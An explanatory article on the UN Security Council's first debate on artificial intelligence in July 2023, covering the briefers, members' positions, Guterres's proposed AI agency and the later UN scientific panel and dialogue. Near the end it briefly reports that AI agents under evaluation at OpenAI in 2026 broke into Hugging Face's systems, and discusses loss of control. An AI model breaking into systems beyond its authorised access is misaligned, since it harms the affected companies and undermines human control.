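# The UN Security Council's first debate on artificial intelligence, 18 July 2023

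## How artificial intelligence came before the Security Council

On the morning of 18 July 2023, less than eight months after the company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom chaired the Council that month and chose the subject. Three people briefed the members: the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude; and Zeng Yi (Yi Zeng in the UN's documents), a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on the ethics of AI. The fifteen member states then said what they hoped for and feared from AI, and how involved they wanted the UN to be. They did not vote on a text or issue a statement, and nobody had planned for them to.

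### What the Council can do

The Security Council has primary responsibility within the UN for international peace and security. It can impose sanctions, send peacekeepers and authorise the use of force, and its decisions bind every UN member state. The General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, can only make recommendations on such matters. Five of the Council's members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A Council resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it.

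The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members in English alphabetical order. The president chairs the meetings and can propose some of its own, usually with a concept note, a short paper that sets out the theme and questions for members to address. Diplomats call the most prominent of these meetings a presidency's signature events. Adding a new subject to the agenda is fairly easy because the agenda is a procedural matter, to which the veto does not apply, so a permanent member cannot block a topic alone. Agreeing on a text is much harder. Any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and a presidential statement, a weaker text that the president issues in the Council's name, needs the consent of all fifteen members.

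*The UN Security Council Handbook*, published by Security Council Report, a think tank that follows the Council's work, lists four kinds of public Council meeting: open debate, debate, briefing and adoption. Members meet for an adoption to pass a text. In an open debate, any UN member state may ask to speak. In a briefing, the Council hears from officials or outside experts, and its members then usually respond. Britain convened the July 2023 meeting as a briefing, though Guterres and several ambassadors called it a debate, which it was in the ordinary sense. Delegations had to write speeches but did not have to negotiate a text.

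Any Council member may also convene an Arria-formula meeting, an informal session named after the Venezuelan ambassador who began the practice in 1992. These meetings can include a wide range of guests but cannot produce a Council decision.

### Earlier meetings on technology

New technology mostly came before the Council through informal meetings. Umayam and Niederberger (2024), in *Science and Technology at the United Nations Security Council (Part 2)*, found that before 2016 members discussed computers and networks chiefly as tools for terrorists. Spain and Senegal then convened an Arria-formula meeting on cybersecurity in November 2016, and others followed, most of them initiated by elected members. Ukraine used its 2017 meeting on hybrid war to name Russia as the leading practitioner, and in March 2020 Estonia, Britain and the United States blamed Russian military intelligence for cyberattacks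 on Georgia.

AI entered the Council's discussions on 17 May 2021, when China held an online Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies. Kenya and Mexico, also Council members at the time, co-organised it, with the cooperation of non-members Egypt, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The organisers' concept note put AI first among four families of technology, ahead of digital technology, biotechnology and new materials, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2021). The plan surprised people because, as Roberts pointed out in *The UN Security Council Tackles Emerging Technologies*, China usually wants fewer broad themes on the Council's agenda. She read the meeting as expressing China's view that states should write the rules for technology.

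China's representative talked about development, fair access for poorer countries and better equipment for peacekeepers. Kenya's representative instead warned of great powers fighting over the future of the internet, Britain's criticised authoritarian states for surveillance and censorship, and the American representative described facial recognition and genetic sequencing as instruments of political control. Russia did not attend. Umayam and Niederberger concluded that the discussion had probably gone in a direction China did not want.

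Three formal meetings followed. On 29 June 2021 Estonia's prime minister, Kaja Kallas, chaired an open debate on cybersecurity, the first formal Council meeting on that subject. Estonia wanted to establish that existing international law applies in cyberspace, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Estonia's presidency in UN Security Council in June 2021*. The debate did not produce an outcome text.

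India's open debate on technology and peacekeeping, on 18 August 2021, did produce a presidential statement. The UN Security Council's *8838th meeting* (2021) shows how members agree on such statements before the public speeches begin. India's foreign minister opened the sitting by noting that the members had already agreed on the text, which they had negotiated in private. AI had a small part in this meeting too. Guterres mentioned that the UN mission in Mali was using machine learning to find hate speech in radio broadcasts, and that the mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had an AI tool for tracking what people on social media thought of it.

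The last of the three was a US briefing on technology and security on 23 May 2022. The United States did not ask the Council to adopt a text. Its ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had said beforehand that it was "long past time" for the Council to grapple with digital technologies, according to Security Council Report's *Technology and Security* (2022). No speaker argued that the subject was outside the Council's remit, though Russia came close to arguing this about AI in July 2023.

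Umayam and Niederberger attribute India's success in getting a text, and China's failure to get one, to framing. India asked what peacekeepers needed, which nobody opposes, while China asked about technologies in general, some of which governments use against each other or against their own citizens. This is plausible, but the comparison is not a fair test because China held an Arria-formula meeting, which could not have ended in a Council text. The other two formal meetings are better evidence, since both had broad themes and ended without a text, although the United States had not sought one at its meeting. Britain's theme in 2023 was as broad as any of these.

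Security Council Report's forecast of 2 July, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described the planned meeting as the Council's first formal one "focused exclusively on AI". James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, called it the Council's first discussion of AI, and Guterres called it the first debate. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said in his speech that China had brought AI to the Council's attention in 2021. He had a point, although the 2021 session was informal and also covered three other families of technology. AI did not get its own agenda item in 2023. Britain placed the meeting under "Maintenance of international peace and security", the same general heading that the United States had used the year before.

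### What Britain wanted

AI became front-page news between the American briefing and the British one. ChatGPT, a form of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video), appeared in November 2022 and had 100 million users within two months, according to the figure Guterres gave the Council. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just told the US Senate that an agency should license the strongest systems. In June Guterres said that the alarm bells were "deafening" and that the developers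 were ringing them loudest, as Newsday's *UN council to hold first meeting on potential threats of artificial intelligence* (2023) reported.

On 29 March 2023 the British government published a white paper on regulating AI at home. Under its five principles, AI should be safe and secure, people should be able to find out how it works, it should treat them fairly, someone should answer for it, and anyone it harms should be able to challenge the result. The plan relied mainly on existing rules in each industry. On 7 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host the first major summit on AI safety later in the year. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview published the day before the Council met, treated the meeting as part of this wider British campaign.

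James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, said on 27 June that Britain wanted "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks of AI" and on how international cooperation could promote its safe and responsible use. PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, titled the interview *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023), but nothing Kariuki said went that far. The ambassador, Barbara Woodward, spoke on 3 July of "a multilateral approach" and a "global effort", but she described the meeting itself as a chance for the fifteen members to hear experts and start a conversation. The British government was relying on existing regulators at home, so it had little reason to ask the UN for a new one.

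The concept note fits the modest reading. Woodward (2023) sent it to Guterres in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, four days before the meeting. The UN dated the circulated version 17 July, although delegations may well have seen a draft sooner. The note began with AI's benefits, many of them close to the UN's daily work. AI could flag ceasefire breaches as they happened, make mine clearance more accurate, or let a mediator consult a large group at once in their own dialects. The UN refugee agency's Jetson project already tried to forecast where people would flee.

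The risks Britain listed were disinformation, cyberattacks, the design of weapons of mass destruction and the spread of AI through armed forces. It also cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers said false information severely hindered their missions. In one sentence, it repeated the warning of "many leading experts" that more general AI might endanger humanity, while noting that such AI did not yet exist.

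The note closed with three guiding questions for the members:

1. How can they promote the safe and responsible development of AI, so as to maintain peace and security, and still seize what it offers for sustainable development?
2. How can AI improve the UN's tools for peace and security, and what protection might UN peace operations and peacebuilders need against its effects?
3. How can the Council better monitor and prevent the risk that AI makes conflicts and instability worse?

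All three questions begin with "how". Britain took it as settled that the Council was the right place for the subject, but some members did not. Only the third question concerns a power peculiar to the Council, and Britain's note proposed little on it. Members could take account of AI "in relevant mandates and resolutions". For example, the Council might add a paragraph on disinformation when it next renewed a peacekeeping mission. Britain did not suggest a new body or an investigation, or ask the Secretary-General to report back.

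### A change of briefers

In its forecast of 2 July, Security Council Report expected the experts to be Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, a co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. It did not expect the meeting to produce an outcome, and no text was adopted on 18 July. Britain had not yet announced any names. On 27 June Kariuki had mentioned only "two AI experts", and PassBlue still had no names after Woodward's press conference on 3 July. By 14 July the concept note listed Clark and Zeng instead.

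There is no documented reason for the change in the concept note, the press previews or the verbatim record, and Hassabis and Lee may never have agreed to speak. The panel still had one speaker from a leading Western AI company and one from the Chinese AI world, which suggests that Britain cared more about that balance than about the particular people. But the substitution changed what the Council heard. Zeng, a scientist at a state academy, took the place of Lee, an investor. Hassabis ran a laboratory inside one of the largest companies in the world, while Clark came from a much smaller rival and used his time to argue that governments should not leave AI to companies.

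### The sitting

The meeting ran from 10.05 a.m. to 12.15 p.m., according to the official verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). A photograph in ClickOrlando's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023) shows Clark speaking by video on a screen in the chamber. The record does not make clear whether Zeng took part in person or by video. Both men attended under rule 39 of the Council's procedure, which lets members invite outsiders to supply information. They spoke after Guterres and before any government representative. No state from outside the Council spoke.

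Four governments sent ministers. Cleverly, the only one from a permanent member, chaired. The others were Japan's state minister for foreign affairs, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister and the United Arab Emirates' assistant minister for advanced science and technology. The ministers spoke first, and the record gives no rank for the other eleven speakers. Woodward had taken over the chair by the time Albania's representative spoke, second to last.

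| Order | Member | Seat | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United Kingdom | Permanent | James Cleverly |
| 2 | Japan | Elected | Mr Takei |
| 3 | Mozambique | Elected | Mr Gonçalves |
| 4 | United Arab Emirates | Elected | Mr Sharaf |
| 5 | China | Permanent | Mr Zhang Jun |
| 6 | United States | Permanent | Mr DeLaurentis |
| 7 | Brazil | Elected | Mr França Danese |
| 8 | Switzerland | Elected | Mrs Baeriswyl |
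| 9 | Ghana | Elected | Mr Agyeman |
| 10 | France | Permanent | Mr De Rivière |
| 11 | Ecuador | Elected | Mr Pérez Loose |
| 12 | Malta | Elected | Mrs Frazier |
| 13 | Gabon | Elected | Mrs Ngyema Ndong |
| 14 | Albania | Elected | Mr Hoxha |
| 15 | Russia | Permanent | Mr Polyanskiy |

Two speakers used AI-generated text in their statements. Brazil's representative read out an opening paragraph, then said that ChatGPT had written it and that it contained "conceptual imprecisions". Russia's representative had asked an AI system whether AI threatened international peace, and he quoted its answer at length. Mozambique's minister said that only humans had written his speech.

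### Cleverly's four principles

Cleverly's own statement, which he gave as Britain's representative and not as president, was mostly hopeful. He expected immense gains in medicine and productivity. On security he said that AI could strengthen or upset the strategic balance between states, that it raised moral questions about who answers for lethal decisions in battle, and that it was already changing the speed and scale of disinformation. It might help those who sought weapons of mass destruction, and it might also help to stop them. Then he set out four "irreducible" principles:

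- **Open:** AI should support freedom and democracy.
- **Responsible:** it should be consistent with the rule of law and human rights.
- **Secure:** it should be safe and predictable by design, and should safeguard property rights, privacy and national security.
- **Resilient:** the public should be able to trust it, and critical systems must have protection.

The four principles and much of the phrasing come from the UK Government's *The UK's International Technology Strategy* (2023), which was published in March and covered AI, quantum computing, semiconductors, telecoms and engineering biology. In one of its forewords, Cleverly set the principles against authoritarian regimes, which he wrote had "an alternative vision" of technology, and said Britain would work with its allies so that the free world shaped global standards. Under "resilient", the strategy also included controls on sensitive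 technology. Cleverly mentioned neither the authoritarian regimes nor the controls in the chamber, where the Chinese and Russian representatives were both due to speak after him.

The omissions were tactful, and Cleverly asked for "global unity on essential principles", but his government had drawn up the list as a liberal answer to some of the states he was addressing. China could easily accept "safe and predictable", but it seems unlikely to endorse AI in the service of democracy, at least as Britain uses the word. Cleverly also did not say who would judge whether a system was secure or resilient, or what would happen if it was not.

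On institutions, Cleverly pointed to work already under way in the UN's technical agencies, the Group of Seven, the Group of 20 and the Council of Europe. He closed with Brutus's line from *Julius Caesar* about the tide in the affairs of men. He seems to have expected any decisions to come from Britain's own summit that autumn, where he wanted world leaders to agree on joint steps against the dangers of AI. The summit met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and gave government testing of AI models a large push. It did not result from the Council's meeting, since Sunak had announced it almost six weeks earlier.

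## António Guterres's case for a new UN body on AI

Guterres, who spoke before Cleverly, wanted a new UN organisation devoted to AI, while Cleverly was content to build on existing institutions. At a press conference on 12 June, five weeks before the Council met, Guterres said he would favour an AI agency "inspired by what the international agency of atomic energy is today", and added that only member states could create it, according to Inquirer Business' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*. Jamaica Observer's *UN chief calls for coordinated global action on disinformation* (2023), which also covered the press conference, described the atomic agency as a body based on knowledge, with some regulatory powers.

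### From three difficulties to a new organisation

Guterres began with precedent. Governments had come together at the UN before to deal with disruptive technologies, and had written rules, signed treaties and founded agencies. He thought AI called for the same, with every country taking part. Then he gave three reasons why it would be hard:

1. Powerful AI models are already widely available to the public.
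2. People can move AI tools around the world and leave very little trace, which is not true of nuclear material or of chemical and biological agents.
3. Private companies lead the field to a degree that has few parallels in other strategic technologies.

Guterres said there were already "entry points" for governing AI. States had agreed guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2018 and 2019. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had adopted its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The UN's counter-terrorism office and its crime research institute had advised governments on terrorist uses of AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, ran the annual AI for Good summits. None of this is binding, and it shows only that governments will sign general statements about AI, not that they would accept an organisation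 with powers over it.

Guterres said a good system for governing AI would deal with present problems while building the capacity to monitor future ones, and would include companies, scientists and civil society. He called the UN "the ideal place" to set standards because they had to be global. He also said the UN Charter's emphasis on protecting succeeding generations gave the organization a mandate to act.

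Guterres's argument is weakest where it moves from the need for global standards to the need for a UN body. If standards are to be global, every country should have a say somewhere, but it does not follow that the UN can get countries to agree or that it has to write the standards itself. Other organisations were already writing them. *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024), the final report of the advisory body on AI that Guterres appointed later in 2023, counted 117 AI-related standards by mid-2024, from the ITU and two sources outside the UN. The same report contains a better argument for his conclusion. It found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven most prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, so the UN was the only place where most governments would have a say.

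Guterres then welcomed "calls from some Member States" for a new UN entity. It would help countries benefit from AI and reduce its risks, and would "establish and administer internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". It would also lend expertise to governments, which he said had a huge skills gap, and support joint research on AI for development. He did not name the states, and no ambassador at the meeting said their country was one of them.

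These jobs require very different things from states. Lending out experts requires a budget, while monitoring requires someone to agree to give access to their computers.

### The three models

Guterres named three organisations that might inspire the new body: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The verbatim record joins them with "and", but *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023), the text on the UN's website, uses "or". "And" suggests a body that borrows from all three, while "or" suggests a choice between them. That choice would matter because the three organisations do very different work.

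Proposals to model AI bodies on existing institutions were common at the time. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a stream of academic proposals based on the IAEA, the IPCC or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and cites a 2023 survey that mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Press accounts of Guterres's June remarks mention only the IAEA, so he seems to have added the other two models for the Council.

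**The IAEA** inspects countries' nuclear material and facilities. It was founded in 1957 on the bargain that countries would share the peaceful uses of nuclear energy in exchange for guarantees that nobody would turn it into weapons. A state under inspection declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors then measure the material, check it against the state's accounts, and leave seals and cameras so they can tell on the next visit whether anyone has touched it. If they find cheating, the agency's board can report the state to the Security Council.

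**ICAO** members agree on common technical standards for matters such as aircraft safety and pilots' licences, and each country's aviation authority applies them. ICAO audits these authorities, which oversee the airlines. Countries mostly comply because others can refuse entry to their aircraft.

**The IPCC** assesses published research on climate change but does no research of its own and makes no rules. Scientists carry out the assessments, and governments help set the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. A full assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

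The three difficulties Guterres raised make a fairly good case against the first of these models, the IAEA. Its inspectors can seal a canister of plutonium and confirm a year later that it is still there. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy while leaving the original in place, so checking on the original proves very little. If the developer has published the model, there is nothing left to guard. The IAEA also makes its agreements with governments, whereas the most capable AI systems belong to companies.

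The point about companies is the least serious of the three. IAEA inspectors work in privately owned power stations because governments have agreed to let them in, and governments could agree to inspections of AI companies too. Public availability and easy copying are harder to overcome.

Both of those problems concern finished models, and a partial answer, which Guterres did not offer, is to monitor how new ones are trained. Training a frontier system, one of the most capable of its time, takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. Inspectors could count chips and check what the biggest centres were training. Inspections would not cover models already in circulation or detect the theft of a new one, and the United States and China would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable facilities. But the comparison with the IAEA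 is weak unless the new agency has something physical to inspect, and data centres would provide that.

The advisory body reached a similar view in 2024, though it did not discuss chips. It wrote that nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, largely under state control, and that nuclear weapons are costly to build and difficult to conceal. It expected AI weapons to be neither costly to build nor difficult to conceal.

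ICAO's method suits AI better in one respect, because it leaves enforcement to national regulators rather than inspectors with global powers. The advisory body still called the comparison imperfect. Aviation technology is well established, and national aviation authorities already exist to apply the rules. Civil aircraft are also easy to tell from military ones, whereas the same general-purpose AI model can serve a hospital or an army. There was also little to standardise. Clark told the Council that morning that there were not even best practices for testing frontier systems, and a year later the advisory body found that terms as basic as "safety" and "fairness" had no agreed definition.

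The remaining model, the IPCC, would be the easiest to copy. Scientists can assess published research without entering a data centre, and governments can receive the result without agreeing on what to do about it. Guterres's third difficulty still applies, because companies do much of the important research and decide how much of it to publish. An assessment that took six years would also be too slow, because the AI systems it described would no longer be in use.

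### What the members said

Several of the fifteen members wanted rules, frameworks or even a treaty, but none mentioned the body Guterres had proposed to oversee them.

Russia came closest to addressing Guterres's proposal when its representative, Polyanskiy, said, "We are opposed to establishing supranational oversight bodies for AI." He also rejected any attempt by states to impose their norms outside their own territory. He wanted governments to lead on regulation, companies to follow the law of each country where they operate, and any universal agreement to come from dialogue between equal sovereign states.

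Strictly speaking, Guterres had not proposed the supranational body that Russia objected to. Such a body can bind states without their consent, which none of his three models can do. States join the IAEA and ICAO by treaty, and he had spoken of "internationally agreed" mechanisms. Russia would surely have resisted an agency with inspectors just as much, whatever its legal form. Polyanskiy's positive example was also odd, because he complained that governments had always lagged behind companies in regulating digital technology, then cited a Russian code of ethics for AI that large companies had developed and that created no legal obligations.

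China's Zhang Jun was more receptive, saying that many of Guterres's proposals "deserve our study" and supporting a central coordinating role for the UN. He wanted countries to work out guiding principles together, while each built a system of AI governance in line with its own "national conditions". He also cited a February 2023 paper in which the Chinese government offered to promote an international mechanism open to all countries and a governance framework based on broad consensus. No other permanent member came so close to asking for a new institution. A central UN role and separate national systems are reasonably compatible if the UN coordinates and states regulate, which is roughly how ICAO works, but they leave little room for an inspector who could overrule a government's view of its own conditions.

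The three Western permanent members talked about things other than the proposed UN body. The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, described voluntary guidelines for managing AI risks, President Biden's meeting with the leading companies and a proposed declaration on military AI. France called the UN an "irreplaceable framework" and looked to the Summit of the Future, a UN meeting of world leaders planned for September 2024, to draw up new standards. France was also helping to write rules in the European Union and the Council of Europe. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, told Al Jazeera afterwards that nobody could yet know the most effective way to regulate AI, according to The OWP's *Secretary General Proposes New UN Agency To Mitigate AI Risks*.

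Ecuador went furthest among the elected members. Its representative said that ethical principles were indispensable but insufficient, and called for a legally binding international framework. Except on weapons, he did not say what the framework should require. Gabon wanted a regulatory framework with "appropriate control mechanisms" and the UN as guarantor, which is close to the role Guterres had in mind, but without a new organisation. Malta offered to help develop a global agreement on common standards.

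The United Arab Emirates wanted commonly agreed rules "before it is too late", including ways to stop AI tools from spreading hatred and disinformation. Its minister also warned against overregulation, arguing that research in emerging economies was important for their growth and that rigid rules could hold it back. His speech gave little guidance on which rules to adopt.

Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor its use. In the meantime, he wanted privacy laws and a global digital pact through which advanced countries would share their knowledge. Treaties are slow and costly, which is a reason to wait for evidence, but a treaty that states begin to negotiate only then may arrive long after it is needed. States banned the use of chemical weapons in war in 1925 and did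 not complete a full convention against them until 1993. Mozambique's proposal also depends on a body like the IPCC to judge whether the evidence is credible, and in 2023 no international body had that task.

It was easier for members to welcome the New Agenda for Peace, the policy brief that Guterres was about to publish. He told the Council that it would ask states to do three general things:

- write national strategies for the responsible design, development and use of AI, in keeping with humanitarian and human rights law;
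- start a multilateral process to develop norms, rules and principles for military AI;
- agree on a global framework for overseeing AI and other data-driven technology in counter-terrorism.

The brief would also call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. France, Ghana, Ecuador and Switzerland all spoke well of the Agenda. None of the general recommendations needed a new organisation, and a government could carry out the first by itself.

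Silence on the new body did not necessarily mean opposition, since diplomats write most of their speeches in advance. Still, they had known about the proposal since June, and an ambassador who liked it could have said so in a sentence. The silence of the United States and China mattered most, because an agency with real powers over AI would be of little use without them. The commentary in The OWP noted the "muted reaction" of the permanent members and recommended starting with narrower problems on which states already agreed.

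### The advisory body turns down an agency

Guterres told the Council that his first step would be a high-level advisory board, which would report on the options for global AI governance by the end of the year. He had already announced the plan by 12 June, and he repeated it on 6 July in *Secretary-General's video message to the AI for Good Global Summit* (Guterres, 2023), where he spoke of an advisory body "that I am planning to establish".

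Guterres launched the advisory body on 26 October 2023 with 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The members came from government, business, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. The body published an interim report that December and its final report on 19 September 2024 (UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2024), three days before world leaders adopted the Summit of the Future's main agreement.

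The body's terms of reference required it to consider a new international agency for AI. Its members decided against recommending one for the time being. They wrote that the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. They combined these judgements on the merits and the politics in one sentence, and added that they had kept in mind what was realistic within a year, so it is hard to tell how they would have judged an agency that governments were willing to pay for.

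The members said states might reconsider whether to create an agency if there were a prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, if someone deployed systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state, or if AI showed signs of "superintelligence". The agency could then set safety standards, monitor systems that might threaten international peace, investigate incidents and verify that states were keeping their obligations. It would closely resemble the body Guterres had described, with the functions modelled on the IAEA set out in full. The members also warned that if states waited until a threat had emerged, any response might come too late.

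Instead of an agency, the body recommended seven measures: an international scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The scientific panel was based directly on the IPCC, which the members called a useful model for building a shared understanding before governments try to agree on policy. The standards exchange slightly resembled ICAO, but it would keep a register of standards and look for gaps, not write its own.

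### The panel and the dialogue

The General Assembly soon backed two of the seven recommendations. On 22 September 2024 it adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the summit's Pact for the Future, in which it decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Work on the Compact was also well under way before the Council met. Guterres had proposed it in an earlier report, and Rwanda and Sweden had been leading the intergovernmental process since January 2023, as Security Council Report noted the day before the debate.

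States needed another eleven months to settle the terms, which they adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025 in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from the same country or employer. Every year the panel reviews existing research and publishes a summary that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can issue shorter briefs in between. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together once a year, for two days at most. The Secretariat has to support both from existing resources, though donors may contribute.

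The Assembly also limited both the panel and the dialogue to the "non-military domain", so neither can host the process on military norms that Guterres recommended in the New Agenda for Peace. He had put his proposal to the Security Council in a debate about peace and security, and had said that both military and non-military uses of AI could have very serious consequences. In its resolution, the Assembly recalled six of its earlier resolutions but did not mention the Council's meeting. The meeting gave Guterres a prominent platform, but there is no sign that it led to the panel or the dialogue.

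The panel resembles the IPCC, but it reports every year and governments do not approve its reports. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, says the panel's independence was contentious in the talks. The developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran and more influence over the choice of experts, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone wanted to limit the role of big technology companies, yet four of the 40 experts have their main jobs at American ones. Oweke worries that governments may ignore scientists who work too far from them. At the IPCC, governments negotiate the text line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to disown the result.

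The panel first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. It warned that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This warning counts directly against Mozambique's plan to wait. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticized the report's definition of AI for leaving out the people who develop and train the models, even though elsewhere the panel traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. If he is right, the definition omits the leading role of private companies, which was the third feature of AI that Guterres listed in 2023.

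The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Guterres opened it by again calling for a global governance mechanism, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), so he evidently did not think the panel and the dialogue amounted to one. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an assessment by legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, found governments divided over basic principles. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Participants suggested very little about where states should deal with AI's risks to peace and security. The most promising common ground was wider access to the technology.

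In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its first thematic brief, published on 21 September, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that stopping the agents this time gave no assurance that people could reliably keep such systems under control. The panel announced this finding in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It did not predict a severe loss of control, but suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security as well as corporate governance.

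The panel's faster design has already been useful, because the IPCC could not have assessed a summer's events by September. The episode also brought the panel close to the advisory body's first condition for reconsidering an agency, the prospect of systems that nobody can control. It also showed the limits of the panel's powers. An agency like the IAEA could have sent inspectors to OpenAI, whereas the Assembly authorized the panel to review research but not to demand records or enter a laboratory.

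By December 2026, the UN had a panel much like the IPCC and an annual conference, the Dialogue, that resembles none of Guterres's three models. The only part of ICAO's work that the UN has taken up for AI is a Dialogue topic: how compatible different countries' approaches are. Nobody at the UN inspects AI systems. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and the next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its two chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when states may also decide whether to keep the panel and the Dialogue.

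## Jack Clark's case for government testing of AI systems

Jack Clark spoke straight after Guterres and asked governments to learn how to test AI systems, a much smaller request than a UN agency. He argued that without this ability, governments could not hold AI companies to account, because the companies would always know more than governments did.

Clark had an interest in the matter because Anthropic sells the kind of system he was describing. In his speech he listed its Claude alongside OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The biography on his website says that he wrote about computing for outlets such as Bloomberg BusinessWeek and The Register, then was policy director at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. He sat on the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024, so in July 2023 he was advising a government that might regulate his company.

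Anthropic also stood to gain from a testing requirement. It presented itself as the careful AI company and already tested its own models, so the rule would be easier for it to meet than for a rival that had done no testing. This doesn't make Clark wrong, but he was not simply arguing against his own interest when he called for oversight.

### What the companies had

Clark began by describing how fast AI had advanced. A decade earlier DeepMind, then a small company in England, had taught an AI system to play Pong and Space Invaders. By 2023, he said, systems built with the same techniques could beat military pilots in simulated air combat, stabilise the plasma in fusion reactors and design parts of computer chips. He expected private companies to keep leading the field because they had the computers, the data and the money.

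Clark saw two dangers in the systems themselves. The first was misuse, since a model capable enough in biology to help a scientist might also help someone make a biological weapon. The second was unpredictability. He compared AI developers to people who build engines without understanding combustion, and said that subtle problems might appear only once a system was in use. He thought both dangers were worse because so few companies were building the systems.

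There was no agreed way to test frontier systems. This made it hard for governments to write rules that would hold companies accountable, and it left the companies with what Clark called an "information advantage". He wanted governments to develop reliable tests. He said any sensible approach to regulation would start with such tests, while any failed one would start with "grand policy ideas" unsupported by measurements.

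That last claim is too strong, because governments can do quite a lot about AI without being able to measure it. They can make companies pay for the harm their products cause, which requires a court to examine what happened rather than predict what might. They can also require companies to protect their models from theft. Clark's argument works best for rules that depend on what a system can do, such as a ban on releasing models that would help someone make a weapon, which nobody can enforce without testing the models.

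The representatives of China, the United States and Switzerland took up the theme, though none offered to pay for the tests or require them. China's Zhang Jun wanted evaluation across "the entire life cycle of AI", which is broader than testing finished products. He also said that leading companies should make clear who is responsible for what and avoid developing technologies with seriously harmful consequences. The American representative said that everyone involved had a duty to make AI safe. Switzerland's representative said Clark had made clear that governments, businesses, researchers and civil society needed a common framework.

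### A workforce that companies own

Clark asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of human labour. People can trade it as fast as computers run, and it keeps getting cheaper and more capable. Only companies were producing it, he said, and anyone who can sell the world a substitute for human labour will become more influential over time. He then raised, but did not answer, what he called "huge questions" about who should have access to an artificial expert, who should be able to make and sell one, how governments should regulate that power, and which kinds of expert they should allow.

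People must pass rigorous tests to join the emergency services or the armed forces, and Clark asked why AI should be any different. But exams for people rely on things we already know about people. Someone with a medical degree can almost certainly read the label on a bottle of pills, whereas an AI system may manage the hard task and fail the easy one. A flaw in an AI model is also present in every copy, while a bad doctor harms only his own patients. The law bars doctors who fail their exams from practising, but Clark did not say what should happen to an AI system that failed.

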